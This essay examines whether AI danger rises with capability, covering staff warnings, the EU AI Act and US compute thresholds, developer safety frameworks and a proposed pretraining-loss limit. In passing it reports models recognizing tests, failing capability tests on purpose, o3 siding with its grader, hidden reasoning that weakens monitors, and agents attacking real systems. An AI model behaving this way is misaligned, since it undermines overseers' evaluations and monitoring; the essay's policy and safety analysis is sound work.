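In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had complained publicly that threats to human existence were getting too little attention. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote that month that AI developers sincerely think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026).

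For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke in November to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources included people outside the companies, although Novara Media later described them all as employees. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and pointed to delays it had accepted in training a recent model.

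These sources knew something the public did not. In December, Anthropic disclosed that its best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. This confirms what the staff said about capability, but outsiders still cannot check the staff's claims about danger.

Two dozen sources also cannot show what most employees think. Worried people have more reason to call a reporter, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. There is also pressure in the opposite direction, because employees who own shares in a company lose money if it slows down.

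*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they would behave without human control. If this is correct, more capable models would seem better aligned whether they were or not, which would change how to read nearly all the test results on propensity. The researcher concedes that language models still learn far less efficiently than people, but no longer thinks this limits the danger much.

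The first half of this argument fits the evidence that models increasingly recognize tests. The second half makes the researcher's view hard to refute, because it discounts good behaviour in advance. Good results should count for less as models get better at recognizing tests, but they would count for nothing only if models recognized every test. Records of ordinary use also remain informative. The researcher's own main example, agents that attacked real systems, came from events that nobody had staged as an alignment test.

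### Experts who disagree

Some experts reject the idea that intelligence brings a wish for control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because both evolved in the same social animals. They held that a machine not designed to compete for status or survival would have no drive to dominate, however intelligent it became. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be ambitious by nature, but it does not answer Bostrom's argument that a system with no love of power would still acquire it because power helps with some other goal. The disagreement is then about what training produces, and experiments on that have had mixed results.

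Others think the claim draws attention to the wrong problems. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that AI was already causing harm because of choices made by the companies that built and deployed it. They named the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they wanted rules that forced companies to disclose their training data and held them accountable for the results. On this view, regulators who rank systems by capability will spend most of their effort on the wrong systems.

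The Dutch benefits scandal and the allegations against Character.AI support the critics, because both involve grave harm without advanced capability. Their argument is weaker for misuse, where a lack of skill sometimes stops people from causing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that harm depends on the power people grant AI systems, falls between these two cases. These critics can all accept that a stronger model can do more damage, but they deny that its strength best predicts how much damage will happen.

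### How the claim became law

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act contains the claim almost word for word, stating that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not binding by themselves. This one also lists other influences on risk, including autonomy, access to tools, how a company releases a model and how easily users can remove its guardrails. In the expected-harm product, reach adds opportunities for harm, while capability raises the chance of success and the severity of the harm.

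The Act builds part of the claim into its definition of systemic risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's wording: a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Recital 111 explains that these capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. So a weak model cannot pose a systemic risk in this sense unless regulators give weight to its reach. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has therefore proposed a way to measure reach. It notes that biased models can cause systemic harm through wide use even if they are far less capable than the most advanced models.

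Defining capability by comparison with the best models also means that a model counts as less capable when a competitor releases a better model, even if it can still help a novice make a weapon just as well as before. It would become less dangerous only if defences had improved in the meantime.

In practice, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the line. Annex XIII lists what the Commission considers:

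- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- results on benchmarks, the range of tasks the model can do without extra training, its autonomy and its tools
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access, and its number of registered users

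The rules take breadth into account twice, first by applying only to general-purpose models and then by including the range of tasks a model can perform among the factors in the Annex. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ operations, and counts later training such as reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ operations.

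### Thresholds based on capability

Developers' own safety frameworks rely more on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 defined a "High" level, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level, at which it could open unprecedented ones. The framework required sufficient safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted similar schemes.

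Such frameworks assume that danger rises with capability if safeguards stay the same, and they aim to prevent that rise by adding safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that models' risks will increase with their capabilities "unless AI developers and society's defenders act to make them safer". A threshold for a specific skill measures danger more directly than a threshold for computing power. But the companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and can rewrite the rules. The Singapore Consensus reports that some companies revised their frameworks after models had crossed earlier thresholds.

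The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). It has not become law. The bill assumes the strongest version of the claim, that some systems would remain too dangerous even after people had adapted. Banning precursors makes sense if a developer could get from a precursor to superintelligence before anyone could intervene. But the ban would also cover systems that are not superintelligent, possibly including some already in use. Enforcement would also depend on capability tests, which a model can fail on purpose.

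### From computing power to capability

Lawmakers chose computing power largely because developers know it early. Recital 112 notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. A provider can therefore tell regulators, before a model exists, that it will cross the threshold, whereas dangerous skills cannot be tested until there is a model to test. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. If a model underperforms on tests, that does not change how much computing power was used to train it.

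Computing power is a poor stand-in for capability, which weakens rules based on it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who later contributed to the Singapore Consensus, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for fixed thresholds to work well. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, a hypothetical rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in just over two years.

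Anthropic provided the best evidence yet for this objection in December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) describes a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish expects this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes his argument more credible than if the change would mainly burden others.

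The disclosure may also weaken plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026) raised this worry the next day in *backslashN's Shortform*. If a frontier model needs less computing power, a developer could train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. A reader replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded 10²⁶. California's threshold could then cover those models but miss others that are nearly as capable.

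Training totals also leave out the computing power a model uses when it answers, so a company can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer without raising the total that regulators see. Specialized models can fall below a threshold because they need little computing power to train. AlphaFold needed only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 did, so a threshold low enough to catch dangerous biology tools would also catch huge numbers of harmless programs.

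### A closer measure, with its own blind spot

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is closer to capability than a count of operations is, because it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an early warning.

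Anthropic's chief science officer objects in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that loss ignores everything a model learns in that later stage. The figures below, from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), show how much loss can miss. A lower loss is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
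| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

The link between loss and capability also changes over time. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but capability scores have not sped up nearly as much. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...* estimates that, at a fixed loss, open models still improve 52% as fast as the best open models do (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave similarly, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

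A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would treat every word containing a Z as impossible. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan adds that a worse loss does a company almost no harm, since customers never see it. To make its finished product look weak, however, the company has to sell a worse product or lie.

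Companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this with a shared set of test texts. They support a limit despite its faults, but warn that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Capability could then jump if someone stole those methods or a company abandoned the limit.

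### From capability to danger

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave it uncertain whether more capable models are more dangerous. In December Anthropic published audit scores for four models that had gone through later training at the same time. Misaligned behaviour fell as the underlying model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognizing tests. Still, a rule that treats capability as danger implies that stronger models are more prone to misbehave, and these scores suggest the opposite.

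However, stronger underlying models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has less information. A lower loss could therefore make harmful attempts rarer but more likely to succeed. The audit scores don't measure how often models attempt harm, so nobody can use them to calculate which effect is larger. Kaplan expects monitors to improve along with the models.

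A limit on the first stage of training might increase the danger it was meant to reduce, because companies could respond by putting a smaller model through much more reinforcement learning, the stage at which o3 came to side more with its grader. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, according to 机器之心, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. The company would keep loss as an early warning but combine it with capability scores measured after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. It would also let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access to models that nobody outside has seen.

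No threshold for computing power, loss or capability would have covered the Dutch tax authority's fraud-risk model. The AI Act has separate rules for such systems, which apply to any AI that helps public authorities decide who receives essential benefits, however weak or narrow the system is.
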